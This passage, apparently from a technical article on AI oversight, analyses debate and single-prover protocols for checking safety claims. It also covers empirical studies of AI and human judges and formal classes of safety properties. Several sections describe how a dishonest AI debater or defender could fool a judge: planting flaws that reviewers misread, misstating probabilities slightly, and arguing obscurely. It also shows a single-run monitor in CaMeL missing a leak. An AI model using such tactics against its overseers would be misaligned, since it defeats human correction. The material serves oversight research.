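A protocol can pass the filter and still not work in practice. The debate theorem relativises, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A shared oracle also leaves out anything that only one AI knows or can see. Not every protocol has to pass the filter, either. For example, the original door program doesn't need an officer, and the judge can write the register into the formula. In that case, the obstacle to using a single prover is the amount of computation the sum requires.

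A coin-tossing oracle is also very different from a person. Chang and colleagues wrote their paper to refute the hypothesis that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds in the real world. The hypothesis fails here because, without an oracle, one prover can prove every co-NP claim. Fortnow argues against drawing any conclusion from random oracles. The argument applies to people for a narrower reason, which is that nobody can put the officer into an equation or get an answer about the situation (3, 4).

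However, a neural network could learn to predict many of the officer's decisions, since an officer who admits a plumber at 3:00 will almost certainly admit one at 3:05. Sum-check would work on the network because it is arithmetic that anyone can write down. But the proof would only show that the program is safe according to the network's predictions, which wouldn't help the company in cases where the officer would decide differently.

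### Single-prover protocols for human judgement

Chen and colleagues accept that a useful protocol has to allow for human judgement, but they want to do without the second AI. They object that debate needs two AI systems with equal abilities and proper incentives to debate, and that one of them has to be truthful. The last assumption worries them most, because it rests on the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

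In the one-move debate, these objections are valid only for the "safe" verdict, which depends on a refuter that is able and willing to find a flaw if one exists.

A proof from one AI can't replace debate in every case. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that for some computations that make t queries to a random oracle, every single-prover protocol requires the judge to make a number of queries that grows at least as fast as t. This holds even if the protocol is interactive and a cheating prover is assumed to have limited computing power. Chen and colleagues explain that if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the judge has to check them all.

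They get round this limit by considering computations that don't depend on every answer. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a company wants to know whether it handled most of 10,000 complaints fairly, the officer judges each one, and the result is never closer than 55% to 45%. Changing 4% of the answers can't reverse the majority, so the computation is 0.04-robust.

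In the simplest of their protocols, the prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the officer with its answer. It sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, so that it can later reveal any entry but can't change one. It then uses Joe Kilian's standard cryptographic protocol to prove that the answers on the list lead to the claimed result. Kilian's protocol works here because the list replaces the officer, leaving no black box in the calculation. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random, 50 in this example, and asks the real officer those questions.

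If at most 4% of the answers on the list are false, the result is still right. If more are false, the chance that 50 random checks all miss them is at most 13%, and 150 checks reduce that to 0.2%. The officer answers 150 questions instead of 10,000, and no second AI takes part. The guarantee holds against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a slower version that holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

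They defend robustness as a natural demand. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that a few human answers could overturn isn't worth much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest rephrasing the questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

Another of their protocols places no restriction on the computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes its questions as one polynomial and the answers as another, and the judge checks one against the other at a random point by asking the oracle a single question. As in sum-check, that point is almost never a real case, so the oracle must also answer questions about points such as (3, 4). Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, which anyone can extend to such points using a fixed formula. They describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles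 that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a protocol in which the oracle digitally signs each answer, as a physician might sign an assessment or a laboratory its test results. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that they support its claim without showing them all. The judge doesn't need an honest opponent or a robust computation, but it has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret.

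### One bad request in 2^64

A universal claim is about as far from robust as a computation can be. The exhaustive test of the door program says "safe" only if all 2^64 answers are good, and changing a single one reverses the result. The test is therefore ε-robust only for ε below 1/2^64, and the judge in the protocol of Chen and colleagues would have to make more than 2^65 random checks, over twice as many as there are requests. Zhang and colleagues work with the same odds in a milder case, a conference organiser who checks one of a schedule's J requirements at random and is sure to catch a conflict only with probability 1/J. (Fractional block sensitivity, a measure of how easily a few wrong answers that sampling would miss can change a conclusion, refines this idea of fragility.)

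Asking more people makes it worse by this measure. Suppose three officers judge every request and the majority decides. This protects the company against one officer's occasional mistake, but the test now involves 3 × 2^64 answers, and changing two of them is enough to reverse the result. That is a smaller fraction than before.

Sum-check avoids the problem by turning the formula into a polynomial, which spreads the one fault across nearly all the points the judge might pick. This method doesn't work on an officer's judgement, so a single bad request remains just one among 2^64.

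Signatures remove the need for robustness, but the prover still can't prove the door program safe by exhaustive test, because it would have to get the officer's signed answers to 2^64 requests. A refuter that has found the bad request needs only the officer's answer to that request.

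## What if the judge cannot check the counterexample alone?

The judge of the door program checks a counterexample by running the program once, which takes a fraction of a second. Other checks take polynomial time but are still too long for any person to complete. Suppose the company also asks the AI for a plan to evacuate its headquarters. An input x now describes where a fire starts, when it starts, and who is in the building. The safety check S follows the evacuation through 5,000 steps and returns 1 if everyone gets out. At each step, a fire officer has to answer a question, such as whether a visitor would walk past a smoky stairwell to reach the marked exit.

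The refuter submits a counterexample in which a fire starts in the second-floor kitchen at three in the morning, and claims that two cleaners never get out. At two minutes a question, the fire officer needs 167 hours, about four working weeks, to check this claim.

### Checking one line of a long check

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on doubly-efficient debate shows how to settle such a dispute with a single question to the officer. The protocol has three steps:

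1. One debater writes out the whole check as a transcript, with one line per step. Where the check asks the officer something, the debater fills in the answer it expects the officer to give.
2. The other debater points to a line that it says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that line and the earlier lines it depends on. If the line reports an answer from the officer, the judge puts that one question to the officer. The author of the transcript wins if the line is right and loses if it is wrong.

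A line counts as right if it follows from the earlier lines it uses, even if those lines are false. If every line were right, the transcript would be a true record of the check, so a transcript that ends in the wrong result must contain a wrong line. An honest opponent finds a wrong line by running the check itself and looking for the first line that differs from its own record. The earlier lines all match the true record, so this line can't follow from them.

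For a check of T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, hardly more than running the check once. The number of questions to the officer doesn't depend on the check's length. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The paper calls this arrangement cross-examination, a term that also covers questioning separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers.

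If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, a slower version of the debate works. The debater who wrote the transcript states where everyone in the building is at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half of the account is false. They then repeat this on the disputed half, and after 13 rounds they have narrowed a dispute over 5,000 steps to one step. The debate about counting primes used the same halving.

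The debaters run the check without consulting the officer, so they must predict the officer's answers. The theorem assumes that they predict accurately on every question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### Who supplies the input

The protocol extends to NP questions. The side arguing "yes" first produces a witness, or certificate, and then writes out the transcript showing that the witness is good. In the paper's example, a researcher asks an AI to devise and carry out a plan to find out whether caffeine helps students learn. The witness is the plan with its justification, and checking it involves many judgements, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw.

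For a universal safety claim, the roles are reversed. The NP question is "Does this plan fail in some fire?", and the refuter argues "yes". The refuter supplies both the fire x and a transcript that ends with S(y, x) = 0, and the defender looks for a wrong line. If people fail to get out in fire x, an honest refuter's transcript has no wrong line and the defender can't win. If the plan is safe, every transcript that ends in 0 has a wrong line, and the defender can find it by running the check once on x, even without having thought of that fire beforehand.

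The same reversal works for a law or a contract. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who passed the laws did not notice. A refuter would describe a situation in which one of those phrases takes effect, then argue line by line what the text would let Moses do. The judge would have to settle one disputed line instead of reading the entire law with a team of lawyers.

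In the theorem for NP questions, the honest debater runs in polynomial time "given a witness". For a universal safety claim, the witness is the bad input, so the theorem assumes the refuter already has it. The time spent finding it doesn't count, and a refuter that needed 585 years to find a bad door request would still be classed as efficient. The protection against unsafe outputs depends on this assumption, but the protection against false alarms doesn't, because the defender only has to answer the input it receives. Doubly-efficient debate therefore lets the judge check a counterexample with little work, but it doesn't change how often the refuter finds one.

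The transcript can also be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that an AI's reasoning may not break down into steps that people can judge. It replies that an AI's reasoning and a person's judgement are both computations, and that many computer scientists expect any computation to have an equivalent on a standard machine that is at most polynomially slower. But a polynomial slowdown can still be too large. If an AI reaches a conclusion in 10,000 steps and the version that people can judge needs the cube of that number, the transcript has a trillion lines. The debaters could shorten it by citing conclusions that only an AI can assess, but this allows obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the false step.

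### How few bits the judge has to read

In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put an exact figure on the judge's reading. They treat the check as a circuit, a calculation broken down into gates that each combine two bits into one. In the cross-examination, the judge reads only the number of the disputed gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. The total number of bits is at most

log₂(circuit size) + 3.

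For a billion gates this comes to about 33 bits, or roughly four typed characters. Doubling the size of the check adds one bit.

The paper's main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. With cross-examination, the judge can decide every problem in the class by reading this many bits. The judge can't decide any problem outside it, because so few bits limit which positions matter. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, has at most 2^ℓ positions it could ever read. If ℓ is a fixed multiple a of log₂ n, this is at most n^a positions, which is polynomial in n. The debaters can leave out everything else, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as advice, can hold every move the judge might make.

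By the same count, if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who makes random choices and accepts some error must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure leaves out the constant multiple in their own theorem. If the judge's circuit has n³ gates for an n-bit input, the bound is 63 bits. This is still very little reading, but the bound counts nothing else. It leaves out the work of the debaters, who have unlimited computing power and one of whom has to write out the value of every gate. It also counts each bit equally, whether the judge reads a digit on a page or needs an answer that takes the fire officer all afternoon. The paper leaves open how questions to a human would change the total.

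The bound also leaves out what the judge must know to understand the bits. A computer that stores the whole circuit can look up gate 612,904,117 and test it, but a person needs to be told what the gate stands for. Zhang and colleagues recount a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Smaller checks can still help when each one is much easier than checking the whole argument or calculation. In an example with assumed figures for mental load, Zhang and colleagues show that five random checks of a matrix multiplication meet the example's error targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not.

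### When the officer's answers vary

So far the officer has given the same answer every time. To allow for people who don't, the 2023 paper uses a stochastic oracle, which answers each question "yes" with some fixed probability, independently each time. The debater who writes the transcript then states a probability for each answer. In the caffeine example, this debater might exclude a study as flawed and state that three in four raters would agree. If the other debater objects, the judge asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

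Before the transcript can continue, the debaters must draw a definite "yes" or "no" at random. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole-number part, and the answer is "yes" if the result is at most 0.75. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't steer the outcome.

A liar could still misstate every probability by too little for the judge to notice. Suppose the evacuation check returns "unsafe" if the officer says at any of the 5,000 steps that somebody can't get out. The true probability of this is zero at every step, but the refuter writes 0.02% each time. The judge would have to ask the same question thousands of times to tell 0.02% from zero. Yet with 5,000 draws at 0.02%, there is a 63% chance that at least one comes up "can't get out", so the safe plan would probably fail the check.

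To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the check to be K-Lipschitz. If no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result must change by less than K times δ. For the check that fails on a single bad answer, K is about 5,000. For a check that follows the majority of 5,000 answers, K is below 10 if 60% of people would say "yes" to each question. A universal claim resembles the first check, but in the debate the condition applies only to the check on the one input that the refuter names.

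The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the check. But the constant in the written protocol is so large that the judge would need about 20 million answers even for K = 1, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning each debate, so the judge would also have to repeat the whole procedure and take the majority result. For a check with 5,000 questions, asking the officer every question several times would take fewer answers.

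### When the judge is wrong in a predictable way

Asking more officers doesn't correct an error that most of them share, such as underestimating how long people take to leave their desks. Because of such an error, the refuter can win with a harmless input that looks harmful, or lose with a real counterexample that looks harmless.

A low error rate gives little protection against false alarms, because the refuter chooses the input. If a judge misreads one door request in a million, it still misreads about 18 trillion requests. A refuter that knows the judge's habits needs only one of these to get a safe program rejected.

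With real flaws, the advantage can pass to the defender. If a program mishandles many requests, the refuter can pick one that the judge will read correctly, but a defender that plants a single flaw can choose one that the judge will misread. Such flaws can also arise without any intent to deceive. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

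Automated checks have systematic errors as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an audit of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks with tests. AI reviewers flagged at least one problem in 646 of them. One test required a program to produce three files all named "txt", which would overwrite one another. A refuter could truthfully point out that a correct program fails this test. The counterexample would be valid under S even though the error is in S itself.

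The 2023 paper leaves open what debate can guarantee if the oracle is wrong on some questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, proposes a partial answer. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In its protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may mark at most a fraction ε of all possible questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

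Bob's list of marked questions would be far too long to write down. The post suggests freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question, whether it would overrule the human. The judge can sample questions at random to check that the copy doesn't overrule the human too often. But the copy must have worked out in advance which judgements to distrust, which the post describes as potentially very hard.

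The rule works poorly for universal safety claims. If the defender plays Alice, the refuter can defeat any plan by overruling the officer on just one of all possible fires. A commenter on the post raises a similar worry about an oracle that reports which computer programs eventually stop. The questions about any one program are such a tiny share of the total that Bob could rewrite them all.

The refuter could play Alice instead and argue that the plan fails in the kitchen fire. Suppose the defender may then overrule 1% of the 5,000 answers in that check, or 50. A fire that strands 300 people for separate reasons would still count as a counterexample, but not one that strands two cleaners behind a single locked door. The protocol makes the verdict robust by ignoring harm that depends on only a few judgements.

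The fraction ε also depends on which questions are counted. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer towards strange questions, almost all from the other 1%. Researchers can observe which questions come up in debates, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly. Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. One suggestion in reply is to give larger and more expert teams more time and see how often the answer changes. Another is to raise ε until the AI systems stop making useful progress and then lower it slightly, though someone in the post's discussion admits that this "isn't amazing".

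### Do weak judges decide better after a debate?

Elasky and colleagues summarise two 2024 studies that tested whether debate helps judges. Khan and colleagues found that it helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, while Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. A debate about a counterexample is closer to the situation Kenton and colleagues studied, since the judge has the program and the input.

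Elasky and colleagues studied that situation using AI systems in every role. A stronger model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the baseline, the solver argued for its own solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

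| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in score from the critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

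The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge tested the critic's claims. These judges became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong solutions. These differences may explain the gains, but Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that this is a hypothesis based on only five pairings.

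Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This favors the one-move debate, in which the refuter sends only one message.

The benefit depended heavily on how weak the judge was. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic. When they also simplified the judge's instructions, which had pushed it to look for its own failing input, the gain fell to 1.9 points, which could be chance. In a sample of cases, both debaters rightly accepted a solution but the judge changed its verdict to "wrong" after the full debate. The judge had often invented a counterexample in these cases, sometimes with arithmetic mistakes.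 Running the program on that input would have exposed the error, so a company with executable code has no reason to have a model trace the code instead.

No such test exists for most expert questions. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure on 620 multiple-choice questions from science and other specialist fields. They chose questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Two weaker models served as judges.

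| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each expert | 57.0% |
| The cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

A judge who picked randomly between the experts' two answers would have scored 50%, so on average the debates did not help these judges tell which expert was right. The cooperative result is also little evidence of the judges' ability, because when the experts reached agreement, the judge adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, including when it was wrong. Always trusting the more accurate expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts reason in good faith and say that a dishonest one would endanger both procedures, so cooperation cannot be relied on against a defender that may have planted a flaw. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than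 cooperation.

Debate has helped people more clearly than it helped these AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants, who chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a mistaken view of the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Even after the debate, their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They had two persuasive texts to weigh and no disputed step that they could test. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

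Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When human judges voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion before the final answer did not raise it further. In panels of three copies of one AI model, discussion did some harm. A judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In seven-member panels drawn from five different models, this pattern reversed and discussion improved accuracy.

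Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member panels of its five best AI judges. The best panel was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%), because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

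## Which safety claims have no single checkable counterexample?

Even a judge who never makes mistakes needs something to check. For the door program, the judge can check one bad request. Other safety claims can be false even though no single input shows it, so debates about them need more moves or a different kind of evidence.

### "Never" and "eventually"

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided claims about programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "the door never opens for someone without a valid credential" is a safety property, while "everyone with a valid credential eventually gets in" is a liveness property. This use of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, because a door that never lets people out of a burning building may violate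 only a liveness property.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally define the distinction between safety and liveness properties. They describe a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. If a run violates a safety property, some finite part of it already contains the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A recording of the door opening for the wrong person shows such a violation. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite recording ends. For example, a visitor who has waited an hour may still get in a minute later.

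Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. A safety property alone is not enough, because a door program can satisfy "never admit the wrong person" by locking everyone out. For AI agents, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) pairs the safety rule that an agent never holds two conflicting commitments with the liveness rule that it eventually responds to every high-priority request.

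The company can make a liveness claim refutable by adding a deadline. If the door must respond within ten seconds, an eleven-second recording of it not responding can refute the claim. Without a deadline, the refuter may still be able to show that the program is stuck in a loop in which the door never responds. If a deterministic program receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. But a program with 64 bits of memory can pass through 2^64 states before it repeats one, so the loop may be too long for the judge to check.

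### Leaks that show only in a pair of runs

Suppose the door program displays a message after each refusal, and the message must not reveal who is on the register. A single run that ends with "try again" can't show that the program broke this rule. But if the same request produces "try again" when Ann is on the register and "access denied" when she isn't, the message reveals whether she is on it.

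*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) developed a theory of such claims, which concern a program's whole set of runs. Some can be refuted with a fixed number of runs, k. Refuting the claim about the message takes two. If a system splits a secret into k shares and must never reveal all of them across its runs, a refutation may need k runs.

Clarkson and Schneider show that a claim of this kind about one program is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. In the door example, x becomes a request and two registers, and S returns 0 if the two copies display different messages. The claim is still in co-NP, and the refuter still needs only one move.

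A monitor that watches one run at a time can miss these leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes one in CaMeL, a defence for AI agents that labels data influenced by secrets and blocks emails that depend on it. In the example, a variable called "rich" starts out true, and the program sets it to false unless an account balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL labels the variable only if the program sets it to false, so when the balance is high, CaMeL lets through an email that reveals this. A second run with a low balance sends no email, and comparing the two runs exposes the leak.

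Two runs of a language model can differ by chance, so Garby and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of probabilities. Comparing two runs that use the same random numbers can still give a false alarm. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and displays a secret bit unchanged after heads and flipped after tails. For any fixed toss, the two possible secrets produce different displays. But someone who can't see the toss learns nothing about the secret, because both displays are equally likely whatever the secret is. The judge would have to compare how often each display occurs for each secret.

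In another example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system displays 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and the claim is that the set of possible displays doesn't depend on the secret. No pair of runs can refute this claim, because whatever display the refuter points to, the defender can reply with a run in which the other secret leads to the same display. The debate therefore needs a second move, the defender's reply.

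### Every failure has a remedy

Suppose a fault can leave the door controller in a locked state, which it displays as a 64-bit number x. The AI claims that for every locked state there is a 64-bit reset code z that reopens the door:

for all x, there is a z with S(y, x, z) = 1.

The refuter names a locked state, the defender answers with a code, and the judge tries the code. This is the two-move debate with the roles reversed. The problems it can decide form the class Π₂P (Pi-2), one level above co-NP.

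A locked state with no reset code makes the claim false, but naming the state doesn't prove that no code exists. The judge sees only that the defender gave no working code, which could also happen if a code exists and the defender can't find it. A dishonest refuter can exploit this by choosing a code first and then computing a locked state that the code resets. If that calculation is hard to reverse, the defender faces a 585-year search and loses, even though the refuter knows a working code. An "unsafe" verdict therefore depends on the defender's search ability, just as a "safe" verdict depends on the refuter's.

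For most purposes it isn't enough that a code exists, because a code nobody can find won't open the door. The company can ask the AI for a second program, R, that computes the code from the locked state. The claim then becomes "for all x, S(y, x, R(x)) = 1", and one state where R's code fails is enough to refute it. This claim is stronger, since it can be false even if every state has a code, but it is closer to what the people behind the door need.

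### Fewer than one input in a million

Suppose requests have 30 bits, which gives 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible requests. The AI admits that its program makes mistakes but claims that it mishandles fewer than one request in a million. The claim allows 1,073 failures, so one bad request would not refute it. A list of 1,074 would, and the judge could check them all. With 64-bit requests, however, the list would need more than 18 trillion entries.

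The same jump in difficulty occurs with neural networks. Earlier work had shown that deciding whether any input makes a network violate a rule is NP-complete. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved that counting those inputs is #P-complete, where #P is the class of problems that involve counting a question's certificates. Their exact method repeatedly halves the set of inputs until each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It found 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs for a tiny example network, but it is already too slow for moderately large networks because it has to keep splitting every part that contains both safe and unsafe inputs.

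In a debate, the judge has to follow only one part, as in the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues. The defender splits its total into a figure for requests that begin with 0 and another for those that begin with 1, the judge checks the sum, and the refuter says which figure is false. The defender then splits that half by its second bit, and so on. In this example, the defender reports 700 failures when there are really 1,500:

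| Round | Requests in the disputed part | Defender's figure | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,073,741,824 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 536,870,912 | 400 | 900 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After 30 rounds, one request is left. The defender has said the program handles it correctly, but the judge runs the program and sees that it doesn't. If every figure is true, the last one will be true whichever path the refuter chooses. The judge does 30 additions and one check. Needing only one check matters most if a security officer has to make it, because random testing would need about three million answers from the officer to support the same claim with 95% confidence.

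The debaters have much more to do. As with the primes, the defender must know the exact count for any part the refuter might choose, and the refuter must know enough to recognise a false count. At a billion tests a second, each debater can test every 30-bit request in about a second, but would need about 585 years to test every 64-bit request unless the program's structure offers a shortcut. If the check depends on the officer, the debaters must also predict the officer's answers to about a billion questions for 30-bit requests, and one wrong prediction can make an honest defender's total false.

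This is easier if the rules let the defender state upper limits instead of exact figures, starting with "at most 1,073", and require the limits for the two halves to add up to no more than the limit for the whole. A refuter that knows any 1,074 bad requests can then win without counting the others. Its list is longer than the limit for the whole, so in at least one half it has more bad requests than that half's limit allows. It picks that half and repeats the step until it reaches a single bad request for which the limit is 0.

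The defender of a true claim also needs only a list of at most 1,073 suspect requests that includes every request the program mishandles. For each part, the defender gives the number of suspects there as the limit, so the refuter can't win. Some suspects may be harmless, so the defender can make some wrong predictions as long as it doesn't miss a real failure.

Irving and colleagues point out that such debates also need to describe each part in terms the judge understands. "Requests that begin with 0110" is clear enough, but nobody has an equally clear way to halve the set of all situations in which a contract might apply.

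For a system that acts at random, the failure rate is a probability over its runs. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) defines a counterexample to a limit on that probability as a finite set of bad runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance each hour of deleting a database, and its developer claims that the chance of this ever happening is at most 50%. Each run that ends in deletion has a probability of at most 0.1%, so the refuter has to list 693 of them, one for each of the first 693 hours. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives a case in which no finite set of runs shows the violation. The same is true of the database agent if its developer claims only that the chance of deletion is below 100%. The agent will almost surely delete the database eventually,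 but the probabilities in any finite list add up to less than 100%.

### When the counterexample is a strategy

Suppose an AI receptionist replaces the door program and questions visitors before letting them in. If the receptionist is a frozen program with fixed random numbers, the refuter can work out every question in advance, so a script of the visitor's lines is an ordinary counterexample. But if the receptionist picks its questions at random, the script may answer a question the receptionist never asks. With ten possible questions at each of twenty turns, there are 10^20 sequences of questions. The refuter instead needs a strategy, meaning a rule that gives the visitor's next line whatever the receptionist asks.

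One successful break-in still refutes the claim that the receptionist never admits an intruder, provided the judge can replay it with the same random numbers. To refute the claim that no intruder succeeds more than 1% of the time, the refuter has to submit an intruder's strategy, probably as a program, and the judge has to run it many times.

Refuting a claim that some agent could do a job safely also requires a strategy. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, call a strategy that defeats every possible system a counterstrategy. Suppose a controller must correctly guess whether the next visitor will turn left or right at least once. For any finite list of visitor sequences, somebody could build a controller that waits until the turns so far match only one sequence on the list, then uses that sequence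 to guess the next turn, so no such list proves the job impossible. The strategy "turn the opposite way from the guess" does prove it, because it defeats every controller.

A counterstrategy can be too large for a person to inspect. The one in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016), a case study of a toy forklift, had 3,735 states. The engineers' tool generated Java code for exploring it, but the code was too large to compile, so they had to step through the text output by hand.

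For agents that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate about each action. Each debate still has to cover what might happen afterwards, and chance makes that difficult. A dishonest debater who predicts disaster after 1,000 steps can choose an unlikely but possible event at every step. The whole sequence is then extremely improbable, but the opponent can't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for simulations that involve chance.

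### Inputs without a length limit

A transformer encoder is a neural network that reads and classifies text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any input makes such a network give a particular output. They proved that this question is undecidable for an idealised class of these networks if inputs can have any length, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for every network in the class.

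Limiting the input length makes the problem decidable, but its difficulty depends on how the limit is written. If a limit of n is written as n strokes, the problem statement is at least as long as any permitted input, and the problem is NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, 30 bits can allow inputs of a billion symbols. The shortest bad input may be exponentially longer than the problem statement, and the problem is NEXP-complete. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits, which makes the problem decidable even without a length limit. Sälzer and colleagues show that it can still be at least as hard as any problem in NEXP.

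The judge can't read an exponentially long counterexample. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a 2020 proposal by Barnes and Christiano uses cross-examination to extend debate to all of NEXP. The refuter answers questions about parts of the counterexample without writing it all out, but it must still be able to state correctly what each part contains.

Unlimited running time causes similar trouble. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is safe only if the harmless program never finishes, which no algorithm can determine in general. If the agent is unsafe, a recording of its run up to the dangerous request proves it, but nobody can say in advance how long that recording might be. Franco and Gershenson find that with limits on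 memory and running time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) has a more favourable result for a narrower question. It shows that a randomised algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given agent in a given environment violates the paper's safety conditions within a fixed number of steps. The company can use the algorithm's answer only if it stops the agent after that many steps.

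The table below lists the claims by form. In it, "#" means "the number of".

| Claim | Logical form | Who must supply what | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door never opens for the wrong person | ∀x S(y, x) = 1 | Refuter: one bad request | One |
| Everyone with a credential eventually gets in | ∀ runs ∃ a time at which the door opens | Refuter: a loop, if it is short enough to check | One |
| The message doesn't reveal who is on the register | ∀x, x′ S(y, x, x′) = 1 | Refuter: a pair of runs | One |
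| Every locked state has a reset code | ∀x ∃z S(y, x, z) = 1 | Refuter: a state; defender: a code | Two |
| Fewer than one request in a million fails | #{x : S(y, x) = 0} < 2^n / 10^6 | Defender: a figure for each half; refuter: the misstated half | n rounds for n-bit requests |
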